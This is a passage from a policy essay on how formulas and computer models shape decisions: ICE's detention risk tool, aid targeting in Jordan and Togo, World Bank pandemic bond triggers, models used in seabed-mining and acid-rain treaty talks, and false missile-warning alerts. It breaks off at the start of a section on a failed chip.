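When ICE revised its tool in 2014, it treated disagreement by staff as a fault in the tool. According to a memo, the changes should bring "a decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override" the tool's recommendations. The new formula was more lenient towards some people with little or no criminal record and harsher towards many with convictions. A record of overrides can expose scoring errors, as it might have done in Arkansas, but only if somebody checks whether the overrides were right. ICE instead moved the formula closer to what its officers, who preferred to detain people, were already doing.

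In February 2015 ICE added the Obama administration's new enforcement priorities to the score. Anyone who had crossed the border without authorisation after January 2014 received 14 points for flight risk, and 9 points counted as high. ICE subtracted one point each for living with close family, six months at the same address, military service, a spouse or child who was a US citizen, and owning property, so someone with all five still had 9 points. The tool recommended release only if both risks were low, so these recent arrivals could not get that recommendation however strong their ties to the country. At the same time, ICE stopped adding points for several things that bear directly on flight risk, such as having broken the terms of an earlier release.

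On 5 June 2017, the Trump administration removed the tool's option to recommend release. The Department of Homeland Security said it did this to bring the tool into line with an executive order on immigration enforcement, according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. After the change, the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. It still referred some cases to a supervisor, but much less often than before.

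*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman 2025) compared decisions just before and after that date. Releases, including those on bond, fell from about 10 per cent of decisions to about 5 per cent. Officers had overridden well over half of the tool's recommendations to release people, but almost none of its recommendations to detain. After the tool stopped recommending release, they overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to reverse them. Judges have behaved very differently with bail tools, perhaps because they have no supervisor who can overrule them. ICE changed its flight-risk scoring on the same day, so Hausman can't separate the effect of removing the release recommendation from that of the new scores.

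The formula was not the only cause. Koulish and Evans's *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (2020) found that in the New York area, supervisors' overrides for people who posed little danger to the public rose from about 15 per cent in February 2017 to almost 40 per cent in May. They fell in June, when the new formula began to recommend what supervisors were already deciding. ICE was also arresting more widely, which would have increased the number of detainees with no criminal history even if the tool had stayed the same. That number tripled to more than 43,000 in 2017, according to agency data cited in Above the Law's *ICE's Bond Algorithm Has One Response* (2018).

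Both administrations had changed who went free by editing software, and people outside the agency had little chance to object. The public did not know in 2015 that the tool had stopped recommending bond. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) was the first paper to publish the tool's method, using documents obtained through freedom-of-information requests. In July 2025, by contrast, the government announced that judges could no longer grant bond to detainees who had entered the country without documentation (Bryant, 2025, *ICE Is Denying People Bond to Keep Them Locked Up*). Nine months later, a federal appeals court in New York rejected the mandatory detention policy (Montoya-Galvez, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump administration's mandatory ICE detention policy*).

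## Formulas that allocate aid and emergency money

Aid formulas rank people against each other because the money is limited. An agency that can pay for 120,000 households has to refuse the next one that applies, whereas a judge can release one defendant without jailing another. Agencies in wealthy countries can look up incomes in tax records, but in poorer countries many people farm or work informally and nobody records what they earn, so agencies have to estimate it. The World Bank has financed many of the systems that produce these estimates. It has also used a formula to decide when to give emergency money to whole countries.

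### A weighted sum with a cut-off

A proxy means test is a formula that estimates a household's poverty from visible traits such as housing, assets and family size. To build one, researchers visit a few thousand households, ask in detail about their spending, and record traits that an official could check quickly. They then use statistical software to estimate how much spending rises or falls, on average, with each trait. After that, the agency only needs to ask other households about those traits.

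In an invented country, Afi lives with five relatives in a house with an earth floor. She finished primary school and earns money by carrying passengers on her motorcycle. The formula estimates daily spending per person in dollars.

| Trait | Weight | Afi's household | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | 2.70 |
| Each household member | −0.15 | 6 | −0.90 |
| Earth floor | −0.30 | Yes | −0.30 |
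| Head finished primary school | +0.20 | Yes | +0.20 |
| Motorcycle | +0.40 | Yes | +0.40 |
| Estimate | | | 2.10 |

The cut-off is 1.90, so Afi gets nothing. The weight on the motorcycle reflects what motorcycle owners in the survey spent on average, and Afi may be much poorer than the average owner. If her passengers stop coming and her household's spending falls to 1.50 a day, the estimate is still 2.10, because none of the traits has changed. Selling the motorcycle would lower the estimate to 1.70 and qualify her for aid, but she would lose her living.

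Real tests use more traits. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) built a test for southern Bangladesh that uses 45 traits. It predicts the logarithm of spending, so each trait changes the estimate by a percentage instead of a fixed sum.

An agency that uses such a formula can make exclusion errors, where it leaves out a poor household, and inclusion errors, where it pays one that is better off. If it has exactly enough money to pay as many households as are poor, every inclusion error causes an exclusion error by taking a poor household's place.

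### Takaful in Jordan

Jordan launched its Takaful cash transfers in 2019 with World Bank loans. According to Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023), the country's National Aid Fund first checks whether a household is eligible, for instance whether it lives below the official poverty line. An algorithm modelled on the proxy means test then uses 57 indicators to rank eligible households from poorest to least poor. The fund pays the poorest first, until the places run out. Families receive between 40 and 136 dinars a month (56 to 192 US dollars).

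Most of the data comes from a registry linked to 37 government agencies, and applicants supply the rest. The fund automatically rejects families whose car is under five years old or whose business has at least 3,000 dinars in capital. An older car counts against a family without disqualifying it. Using more water and electricity also counts against a family, because the fund takes it as a sign of higher income. But a poor family may use more electricity because its flat is badly insulated or its fridge is old. In a 2020 study of Amman that Human Rights Watch cites, almost 75 per cent of the low-to-middle-income households surveyed lived in poorly insulated flats.

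The application form also led some applicants to give false figures. The fund had noticed that many people declared no income and high expenses, and to stop false declarations it barred applicants from declaring expenses more than about 20 per cent above their income. Abdelhameed, who works in a coffee shop in Amman, earned 250 dinars a month and had expenses of 460. He could submit the form only after lowering the expenses he declared. Another man, who had been laid off from his job as a pharmacist's assistant, declared an income of 300 dinars that he didn't have. If the declared income is higher than the algorithm's estimate, the fund ranks the family by the declared income, so a family that invented a wage to get past the form's error message could lose its place.

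Some families were excluded by policy rather than error, so more accurate data would not help them. The algorithm counts only the Jordanian members of a household, and Jordanian women cannot normally pass their citizenship to their children. The fund therefore treats most families of a Jordanian woman and a foreign husband as a household of one, which makes them less likely to qualify and limits them to 40 dinars if they do.

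Human Rights Watch based its findings on 70 interviews, 45 of them with people who had applied for Takaful or similar support. The interviews are good evidence of how the form distorts what people enter, but they can't show how often the ranking is wrong. Several people who blamed a car or a shop for their rejection were guessing, because the fund tells unsuccessful applicants only that they are "not among the poorest". The fund would not publish the full list of indicators or their weights, which it said were "constantly changing".

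The World Bank replied that Takaful was among the most redistributive and cost-effective anti-poverty programmes in Jordan. In a statement reported by Texas Public Radio (2023), it said the transfers had been a lifeline for the country's poorest people. The fund said that no single indicator would exclude a family, apart from owning a newer car or a larger business, and that about a quarter of recipients owned cars. Jordan's government cited a simulation in which Bank staff found that the method approximated households' poverty well. None of these replies gives an exclusion error rate, and Human Rights Watch called on Jordan to publish one. The Bank said it expected to publish an evaluation of the algorithm in July 2023.

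More than 400,000 households applied in the first half of 2022 for the 120,000 places that the budget covered. The algorithm determined which households were refused, but even a perfect ranking would have left out at least seven in ten.

### Ranking people by their phone records in Togo

Togo had no household registry when the pandemic began. In April 2020 its government launched Novissi ("solidarity" in Ewe), which paid informal workers around the capital through their mobile phones. To reach the rural poor, the government then worked with the charity GiveDirectly and researchers. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes their method.

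The researchers first used wealth estimates from satellite images to find the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas. They then surveyed several thousand phone users there and matched the answers to records of how each person used their phone. A machine-learning model found patterns of phone use associated with poverty and used them to estimate how poor each subscriber in those cantons was. The aid programme had enough money for the poorest 29 per cent, and paid women about 15.50 dollars a month and men about 13.

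The researchers measured each method's accuracy by the share of the truly poorest 29 per cent it would have missed, both in the rural programme and in a hypothetical national one.

| Method | Missed, rural programme | Missed, national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
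| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Index of household assets | 70% | 46% |
| Ten-question poverty score | No data | 40% |
| Proxy means test | Used as the benchmark | 37% |

The last three methods would have required a full household registry. Aiken and colleagues conclude that targeting by phone records produced 4 to 21 per cent fewer exclusion errors than geographic targeting, and 9 to 35 per cent more than methods that use a registry. These are relative changes, so the fall from 67 to 53 per cent in the rural programme counts as a 21 per cent reduction.

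The rural figures are uncertain. The researchers could not measure spending over the phone, so they used a proxy means test as the benchmark, and that test explained only about 48 per cent of the variation in spending. The 53 per cent therefore measures how often one formula disagreed with another. The national comparison used actual spending as the benchmark, but it made the proxy means test look more accurate than it would be in practice, because the researchers had calibrated the test perfectly to the same data. Real tests become less accurate as the survey behind them ages, and so do phone models. When the model or the phone data was about 18 months old, the share of payments going to the right people fell by 10 to 14 per cent, which nearly cancelled the gain over geographic targeting.

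Many people were never ranked, because only about 40 per cent of those eligible tried to register and 72 per cent of attempts succeeded. At those rates, even a flawless algorithm would have reached only about 29 per cent of eligible people. In rural areas, only 33 per cent of women owned a phone in the 2018–19 survey, compared with 71 per cent of men. People could register on a borrowed phone, but only if they had their own SIM card. The researchers found that the phone model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, so a test of the algorithm alone would have missed this inequality in access.

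*Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) reports a later randomised trial that compared people who received their transfers straight away with people who qualified but were paid later. Those paid straight away reported slightly better food security (by 0.06 standard deviations) and mental health (by 0.07). The ranking had already selected everyone in the trial, so the results don't show how well it chose recipients.

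In the trial, however, the researchers could not detect the same benefits from phone records alone. Phone use could indicate who was generally poor, but it was much worse at indicating who was short of food. In 2022 the researchers had suggested that a similar program might find the people whose spending had fallen most in a crisis. The trial makes that less likely, at least where nearly everyone is poor and the changes are small. Afi's phone records might not show that she had lost passengers, just as the proxy means test did not.

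### Accuracy, cost and paying everyone

An agency that pays for interviews has less money to give away, so the most accurate method is not always the best. Suppose it has to screen 100,000 households, at an invented cost of 4 dollars each for proxy means test interviews or 50 cents each for phone analysis. Based on the national comparison in Togo, the proxy means test would send 63 per cent of the payments to poor households and phone analysis would send 50 per cent.

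| Budget | Method | Left after screening | Reaches poor households |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Proxy means test | $600,000 | $378,000 |
| $1 million | Phone records | $950,000 | $475,000 |
| $10 million | Proxy means test | $9.6 million | $6.05 million |
| $10 million | Phone records | $9.95 million | $4.98 million |

With these figures, the phone method is better for any budget below about $1.75 million. If donors cut an agency's budget but it must still screen the same number of people, the case for the cheaper, less accurate formula gets stronger.

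Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues tested this trade-off using real costs from Bangladesh, where GiveDirectly gave about 300 dollars each to 22,000 households. They repeated the analysis with data from Togo. The proxy means test was the most accurate method in Bangladesh, but targeting by phone records did more good when the budget was small relative to the number of households screened. The researchers used data on social assistance budgets worldwide to estimate that phone-based targeting would be the best choice for up to 30 per cent of countries' programmes.

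They also asked neighbours to meet and agree on who was poorest. This was less accurate than either formula, with accuracy defined as agreement with measured spending. The neighbours were more likely to choose widows and widowers, perhaps because they thought being left alone was itself a reason for help. A formula trained on spending cannot count it as a reason in itself unless somebody changes what the formula predicts. The designers choose spending as the measure of need before any household applies.

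Human Rights Watch would avoid ranking by paying everybody in a broad category, such as all children or all older people. That would remove most of the errors described above and the need to collect so much data. But a fixed budget spread over more people gives each of them less. The rural Novissi budget of 4 million dollars would have come to about 26 dollars for each of 154,238 registrants, or about 89 dollars for each of the poorest 29 per cent. In Aiken and colleagues' simulations, every targeting method did more good than equal payments to all, provided the agency chose the right number of recipients.

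But those simulations assume a fixed budget, which supporters of universal benefits dispute. Human Rights Watch cites an estimate that modest child, disability and old-age benefits for all would cost Jordan less than 1 per cent of its national income in the first year, rising to a little over 2 per cent by 2035. Universal benefits are a serious alternative for a government that can raise the money, but Togo in 2020 had a few million dollars and a few months, so it had to choose who would receive aid.

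### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

A trigger is a threshold, fixed in advance, that releases money or starts an action once it is crossed. After donors responded slowly to the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, the World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility for the world's poorest countries. In 2017 the Bank sold investors $320 million of bonds and arranged another $105 million in similar contracts called swaps. Investors earned high interest, but if an outbreak met the trigger conditions, they would lose some or all of their money and the Bank would pass it on to the affected countries. An outside firm, AIR Worldwide, checked whether the conditions had been met.

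Jim Yong Kim, then the World Bank's president, told an audience in 2017 that cash would now go out "with the first case" of Ebola, according to Alloway (2020), in *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped*. Under the pandemic bond contract, however, the first Ebola payment was due only after 250 confirmed deaths, and only if the disease had spread to a second country (Artemis (2018)). Alloway adds that each of the two countries had to have at least 20 deaths, and that deaths had to be rising at a rate set by a formula.

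Ebola broke out in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 and killed almost 2,300 people. The death toll passed 250 within months, but the outbreak stayed almost entirely inside one country, so the bond conditions were not met and investors kept their money and continued to collect interest. The facility also had a smaller cash fund from donors, which a committee could release in such cases. That fund paid 50 million dollars towards this outbreak and 11.4 million towards an earlier one in the same country.

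*Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*, by Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan, argues that critics were wrong to blame the trigger, because the Bank had designed the insurance for epidemics in several countries and this was not one. That is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it means the mistake was made earlier, when the terms were chosen. Under those terms, almost 2,300 deaths in one country would release nothing, while 250 could release money if at least 20 of them fell in each of two countries. The public had heard a much simpler promise.

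For COVID-19, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these conditions:

- At least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in countries that borrow from the Bank.
- At least 12 weeks since the outbreak began.
- Laboratory confirmation of more than 20 per cent of cases.
- At least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries.
- Exponential growth in cases in the countries that borrow from the Bank.

The growth condition was the last to be met, in the week beginning 31 March 2020. AIR needed the following week's data to calculate it. Its report is dated 16 April, five weeks after the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic. By then almost 150,000 people had died worldwide. The 12-week rule alone meant that the bonds could never have funded efforts to stop a coronavirus outbreak at its start.

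The Bank says the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases when the conditions were met, or 0.62 per cent of the world's total. The money may therefore have come fairly early for them, although countries with few laboratories also report few cases. Meeting the conditions automatically released 195.84 million dollars, the maximum for a coronavirus. A committee still had to divide the money among 64 countries, which it did on 27 April, and the last of it arrived by the end of September.

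Whether the bonds were a bad bargain depends on what they are compared with. Donors came out ahead in cash terms, paying 107.2 million dollars in premiums for insurance that paid out 195.84 million, because a once-in-a-century pandemic struck before the bonds expired in July 2020. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, told Alloway that the Bank already had billions in emergency funds and did not need to pay investors for more. Gunther Kraut of the reinsurer Munich Re, which helped design the bonds, thought the interest was reasonable for a new kind of risk. The Bank did not renew the insurance.

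### What a trigger buys and what it costs

The best argument for a trigger is speed. Ordinary insurance pays after somebody has inspected the damage, which can take months or years, while a trigger needs only a measurement. *Innovative health financing for refugees* describes a Caribbean fund that insures governments against earthquakes, cyclones and heavy rain in this way, and pays within two weeks. African Risk Capacity, a similar pool for African governments, uses weather and crop data to estimate what a disaster response will cost, and pays if the estimate passes an agreed threshold. Its first payouts, to Mauritania, Niger and Senegal, totalled 26 million dollars.

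A trigger also protects a decision from political pressure during a crisis. Governments may delay declaring an emergency because it would frighten investors or cost votes, and donors may wait for one another. If they agree on the conditions beforehand, they don't have to debate whether to act once the crisis begins. Madhav and colleagues cite research that found World Health Organization committees had applied their criteria for declaring emergencies inconsistently. Officials still exercise judgement, but they do so years earlier, when they choose the threshold.

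The drawback of these formulas is that their designers have to predict what will happen, and they can get it wrong in either direction. Madhav and colleagues imagine a trigger that pays after 20 deaths from Nipah virus. An outbreak infects 40 people, 20 of them recover, and the twentieth death comes a week after the others, when the outbreak is already over. The money arrives too late to help contain the outbreak, though it could still cover what the country has spent. A trigger can also change how a government behaves as it nears the threshold. It might put off costly control measures, or it might look harder for cases, which would be good for public health but bad for investors.

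Adding conditions reduces payments that investors would consider unnecessary, but it makes the trigger slower and harder to understand. The prospectus for the pandemic bonds was 386 pages long, and outsiders could not easily check the growth calculation. According to *Consider inequality*, an article from early in the pandemic, only two outbreaks since 2006 would have met the insurance conditions. Weather is easier to insure in this way because rain gauges and satellites measure it whether or not a country has laboratories. A case of Ebola counts only if somebody tests for it, and the countries that most need the money are often the least able to test.

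In the Congo, the committee with a cash fund did better than the automatic trigger. It could transfer money within days of approving a request, and it could respond to an outbreak that the bonds' designers had not planned to cover. The committee could move quickly because donors had paid in beforehand, which suggests that some of the speed people credit to triggers comes from having the money ready. But a country cannot be sure what a committee will decide. Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, accepted that uncertainty when it launched a $500 million fund in 2024. An emergency declaration or a World Health Organization grading of the outbreak opens the discussion, and a committee then decides whether to pay.

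Some triggers are designed to release money before the harm occurs, as in a drought policy developed by African Risk Capacity. This is harder to do for epidemics. The obvious early payment would go to an infected country's neighbours, so that they could watch their borders and train staff, but only countries with cases could receive money from the Bank's facility. Madhav and colleagues think paying neighbours is worth exploring but politically difficult, because a donor would have to explain why it was sending money to a country with no patients while the infected country next door was short of funds.

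## Computer models in negotiations between states

Delegates in treaty negotiations could look at a computer model's results and then sign something different, or nothing at all. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, these models did no more than suggest options, whereas the World Bank's pandemic bonds paid out automatically once an outbreak met their conditions. Two of the models still had a lot of influence. One helped settle what companies would pay to mine the deep seabed, and the other helped European governments decide how far each would cut its sulphur emissions.

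### What the MIT seabed model calculated

In the 1970s delegates from more than 150 countries met to write a law of the sea. They had to agree what companies should pay a new international authority for mining nodules, which are lumps of metal ore found on parts of the deep ocean floor. Nodules in one region of the Pacific are rich in nickel, copper and cobalt, and the United Nations had declared these resources the "common heritage of mankind". Developing countries expected mining to be very profitable and wanted high payments, while industrialised countries, where the mining companies were based, expected low profits and wanted low payments. Nobody had mined nodules commercially, so neither side could prove the other wrong, and by early 1978 the talks were close to stalemate.

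Negotiators could test their assumptions on a model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Lance Antrim, who helped to build it, recounts its history in a chapter of Nyhart's *Coastal Zone and Continental Shelf Conflict Resolution* (1985). The model describes an imaginary mining project. It adds up the costs of exploring, collecting nodules, shipping them and extracting the metals, based on the costs of similar equipment in industries such as offshore oil. It estimates each year's revenue using the nodules' metal content, the share of metal the plant recovers and metal prices. Then it subtracts taxes and payments to the authority, and calculates the internal rate of return, which is the discount rate at which the project would break even. For example, a project that costs 100 dollars today and brings in 110 a year from now has a return of 10 per cent.

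The model began as part of a graduate thesis, and the first calculations took more than a day by hand. The US ocean agency, NOAA, then paid MIT to expand it and put it on a computer. NOAA circulated a draft to government agencies and outside experts, and held a workshop where people from the industry criticised the figures. The team revised the model and published it in March 1978 with an explanation of its assumptions.

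### Why opposing delegations accepted it

Developing countries had good reason to distrust a model that the US government had paid for, especially as some of its builders later joined the US delegation. The MIT team met delegates from these countries at a Saturday workshop hosted by a group of church organisations away from UN premises. The team explained the model in detail and took questions. Representatives of the European mining industry attacked the model, which helped convince developing countries that it wasn't biased against them. Jens Evensen, a Norwegian ambassador whom those countries respected, asked how his own proposal would perform. The team had already tested it, and Evensen said he would use the results to revise it.

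After that, any delegation could ask the team to test a proposal, and a smaller version ran on an Apple II computer at the conference. But Tommy Koh of Singapore, who chaired the financial talks, had scores of possible compromises tested, and by agreement with the US delegation only his group saw those results. Outsiders also had no time to check every change to the program, so delegates had to trust the people running it.

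Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the committee responsible for seabed mining, complained in 1978 that delegates had become "mere spectators" at a contest between experts. A delegate who cannot check a calculation can still reject it, but will find it hard to say what is wrong with it.

### What changed in the financial terms

The model showed that the two sides had different priorities, which gave them room to bargain. Developing countries cared mostly about the total a project would pay, and mining countries about its income in the early years. A company that discounts future money at 15 per cent a year treats a payment of 100 million dollars in year 15 as costing about 12 million today. A negotiator who adds up total payments still counts it as 100 million. Moving payments to later years could therefore please both sides.

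Under Koh's compromise of 1979, a mining company would pay a royalty of 2 per cent on its metal sales until it had recovered its investment with interest, and 4 per cent after that. It would also pay a share of its mining profits, which would rise with the project's profitability from 35 to 50 per cent in the first period and from 40 to 70 per cent in the second.

The United States had run 14 scenarios on an earlier draft and objected that the draft burdened weak projects more than strong ones. Under the final terms, payments lowered the return in one weak scenario from 9.8 to 8.6 per cent and gave the authority 429 million dollars over the project's life. In the strongest scenario, they lowered the return from 26.6 to 23.9 per cent and gave the authority 1.96 billion dollars. The weak project still lost a slightly larger share of its return, about 12 per cent compared with 10 per cent for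 the strongest.

James Sebenius, an economist who worked on the talks for the US government, examined this and three other cases in *The computer as mediator* (1981). He argued that opponents find it easier to be "convinced" by a credible model's analysis than to concede to each other. Neither side tried to reopen the payment terms in the remaining three years of talks, which fits his argument. But the United States refused to sign the convention in 1982 because it objected to other parts of the mining rules, and in 1994 governments dropped the detailed payment terms before any company had used them.

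### From a power station to a forest

Sulphur from coal and oil makes rain acidic, and wind carries it across borders. In 1985 European governments agreed to each cut their sulphur emissions by 30 per cent. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* points out that they did this without an integrated model. States therefore don't need one to reach an agreement, but these governments had no way to decide how large the cuts should be. Participants in the talks recall in Sliggers and Kakebeeke's *Clearing the Air* (2004) that early measurements had shown that emissions should fall, but not by how much.

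The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute in Austria with members on both sides of the Iron Curtain, began building the RAINS model in 1983. Alcamo, Shaw and Hordijk (1991), in *Science and Strategies in Europe*, describe how it estimates each country's emissions from the fuels it burns, and the cost of reducing them with measures such as low-sulphur fuel and equipment that removes sulphur from smoke. The model divides Europe into squares 150 kilometres wide. For each country, a table based on weather and measurements gives the share of its emissions that lands in each square. Førsund (1999), in *Modelling Transboundary Air Pollution*, writes the result as:

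sulphur landing in a square = background + the sum over all countries of (emissions × share landing there)

The next step is to compare this with the critical load, the amount of acid an ecosystem can take each year without long-term damage. Limestone soils neutralise acid, so they have a high critical load, while granite soils have a low one. A single square can contain thousands of ecosystems, and the usual method was to set its limit low enough to protect all but the most sensitive 5 per cent of their area.

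Getting every square down to its critical load would have cost too much, so the target for the 1994 protocol was to close 60 per cent of the gap between the 1980 level and the critical load. A square that received 10 units in 1980 and could tolerate 5 had a target of 7. The program then searched for the set of national cuts that met every target at the lowest total cost.

### Why equal cuts cost more

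Suppose countries A and B each emit 100,000 tonnes of sulphur a year. A sensitive forest receives 40 per cent of A's emissions and 10 per cent of B's, a total of 50,000 tonnes. The target for the forest is 30,000 tonnes. Removing a tonne of emissions costs 2,000 euros in A and 1,000 in B.

| | Equal cuts | Targeted cuts |
|---|---|---|
| A cuts | 40,000 tonnes | 50,000 tonnes |
| B cuts | 40,000 tonnes | Nothing |
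| Reduction at the forest | 20,000 tonnes | 20,000 tonnes |
| A pays | €80 million | €100 million |
| B pays | €40 million | Nothing |
| Total cost | €120 million | €100 million |

Removing a tonne of pollution is cheaper in B, but B has to remove ten tonnes to keep one tonne off the forest, which costs 10,000 euros. A has to remove only 2.5 tonnes, which costs 5,000 euros. When there are many squares and costs rise as each country cuts more, the best solution usually involves cuts in many places. It can never cost more than equal cuts that meet the same targets, because equal cuts are among the program's options.

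Although the total cost falls, A pays 20 million euros more than it would under equal cuts. B could give A 30 million and both would still be better off, but Førsund notes that countries did not use such payments, which conflict with the principle that polluters pay. A government in A's position would therefore have to accept a worse deal for the sake of Europe. It might also worry that its factories would lose business to B's.

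### What negotiators decided for themselves

Hordijk and Amann (2007) report in *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* that negotiators had planned a uniform cut of 60 per cent before RAINS changed the discussion. In 1992 the negotiators asked IIASA to analyse a range of scenarios. In one of them, the share of ecosystems receiving more sulphur than they could tolerate fell from 30 per cent in 1990 to 7 per cent. This scenario, "with minor alterations", became the basis of the protocol that 33 governments signed in Oslo in 1994.

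Governments also bargained over timing. Britain, for example, agreed to cut its emissions to 50 per cent below their 1980 level by 2000, and got until 2010 to reach 80 per cent. A program that finds the cheapest cuts for a given year can't determine how long a reluctant government should have to make them.

Hordijk and Amann, who both led work on RAINS, estimate that the treaty's targeted approach saved several billion euros a year compared with the uniform cut, a plan that governments never carried out. Sulphur emissions in Europe fell by more than 60 per cent over 20 years, but part of the fall came from changes in the fuels countries used.

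The model's builders also had to earn governments' trust. The research team came from many countries, and each government could check the data on its own emissions and costs. Negotiators also compared three different models so that they did not depend on one model's results, according to MIT OpenCourseWare slides summarising a 1999 study of the talks. Governments later used RAINS for a 1999 protocol covering four pollutants, and IIASA used its successor, GAINS, to explore emission limits for the 2012 revision.

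### What the acid rain model left out

RAINS finds the cheapest way to meet a target, but it can't determine whether the target is worth its cost, because it puts no value on damage such as dead forests or lakes without fish. Negotiators who accept a model's results also accept its aim, and minimising cost is only one possible aim. Førsund describes a rival approach by researchers in London and Stockholm, who fixed the budget and minimised the excess sulphur. Even with the same budget and targets, their approach would generally distribute the cuts differently between countries.

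Critical loads looked more scientific than a calculation of costs and benefits, which would have required a price for nature. *Analytic Frameworks and Politics* (Patt, 1998) found that they contained many of the same uncertainties and political decisions, which policymakers overlooked because they wanted to act quickly. For example, the rule that leaves 5 per cent of a square's ecosystems unprotected is a political decision, because no measurement of soil can show that 5 per cent is acceptable. I do not think the haste was a mistake, though, because no method would have been free of such choices.

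Alcamo and colleagues left the cost of saving energy out of RAINS because most countries had no adequate figures, so the model could recommend filters where insulation might have been cheaper. They warned that governments should not base a strategy on RAINS alone. A larger omission was fine airborne particles, which Hordijk and Amann concede both the 1994 and 1999 agreements overlooked. By their account, these particles shorten the average European's life by more than nine months.

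Countries that had little part in framing the problem may see a model's results as less neutral than other countries do. Castells and Funtowicz (1997) argue this from Spain's experience in the sulphur talks, in *Use of scientific inputs for environmental policymaking*. A government that joins late can correct the figures for its own power stations, but it has to argue about them within a framework that other countries designed around the damage they were worried about.

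### Online dialogues in Yemen and Libya

The UN has also used software to hear from people who are not part of the negotiations. In 2020 it held online dialogues with people in Yemen and Libya while its envoys were trying to end the wars there. Participants answered questions in their own words and then rated some of the other answers. The software grouped similar answers and estimated how much support each had among all participants, which quickly showed the envoys' staff what hundreds of people thought.

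In these dialogues, software does part of the envoys' work of listening to people. An envoy who reads only the most popular answers may miss a small group whose objection could wreck a ceasefire. Participants also need a phone, a connection and enough trust in the UN to answer honestly, so they are unlikely to represent the whole country. Neither the envoys nor the warring parties had to act on the results. It is hard to tell whether the dialogues changed either peace process, because nobody can observe how the talks would have gone without them.

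### When a shared model helps

Delegations using the MIT model or RAINS could see the assumptions, have their own proposals tested and refuse the result. Neither the families who applied for Takaful in Jordan nor the immigrants scored by ICE's tool could do any of these things. The power to refuse probably mattered most, because it meant the builders had to answer each government's questions, whereas a benefit agency can ignore an applicant who asks how a formula works.

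However, these are a few successful cases, and most of the accounts come from participants. In these disputes, governments already wanted an agreement and disagreed mainly about costs. Sebenius warned that a model may be irrelevant where negotiators' basic values clash.

The International Seabed Authority (2022) compared a newer MIT model, which it had commissioned for its current negotiations over seabed mining payments, with three others. The MIT team could not open one of the three, a German government model, so it relied on a report and on officials' answers. The marine scientist Andrew Thaler, in *Updated financial model for deep-sea mining makes more sense, fewer dollars* (2024), criticised the newer MIT model for its puzzling manganese prices.

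Negotiators can correct a price in a model more easily than they can correct for something the model leaves out. The International Seabed Authority's *Economic Model of the System of Payments and Stakeholder Feedback* (2020) acknowledges that its analysis does not attempt to estimate the cost of damage to ecosystems and biodiversity. Governments can still use the model to work out how a royalty would affect a mining company's profits, but calculating the royalty more accurately gives people who oppose the mining because of its effects on the seabed little reason to change their minds.

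## Warnings of attack and forecasts of conflict

Officers who watch for a nuclear attack have minutes to judge what a computer tells them, whereas delegates at the law of the sea talks could question MIT's model for months before they agreed to anything. By the late 1970s, American and Soviet computers were turning signals from satellites and radars into a count of approaching missiles, and people decided whether to believe it. The count was wrong in November 1979, June 1980 and September 1983, and each time the officers on duty rejected it, which they could do partly because they had other evidence to compare it with.

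### What American officers could check

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes two kinds of sensor. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine shortly after launch, and ground radars later detect the missile itself. A fault or unusual natural event that causes a false reading from one kind is unlikely to cause one from the other. A missile launched from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one launched from a submarine could take much less.

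The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, analysed the data and sent the results to the Pentagon's command centre, its backup, and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers. All three also received data directly from the sensors that detected submarine-launched missiles, so their officers could compare NORAD's count with the raw signals.

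If something looked suspicious, the posts held a conference call. A second, more serious call, the threat assessment conference, brought in senior commanders and started protective steps such as preparing airborne command posts for take-off. A third would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

### A training scenario on live screens

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack meant for testing appeared on NORAD's live displays. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. In an account written for President Carter and forwarded in Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defence Secretary Harold Brown reported that the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, while the radars, which were working normally, detected none. The satellites showed no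 launches either.

Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed the mismatch within 60 seconds. Brown wrote that a threat assessment conference had dismissed the warning in under six minutes, though according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way. In the meantime, ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him.

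Accounts differ on how far the alarm spread. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, while Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for nuclear forces. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the people involved, but he also wanted to reassure the president.

Investigators could never reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests but was told there was no money, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Test data entered the system as real twice more, on 5 and 6 March 1980. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) attributes the first incident to a radar computer that processed a simulated target as a real one, and the second to an operator in Australia who put a switch in the wrong position. Officers were monitoring both tests and recognised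 the errors at once. NORAD later built a test facility away from the live system, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

### A failed chip

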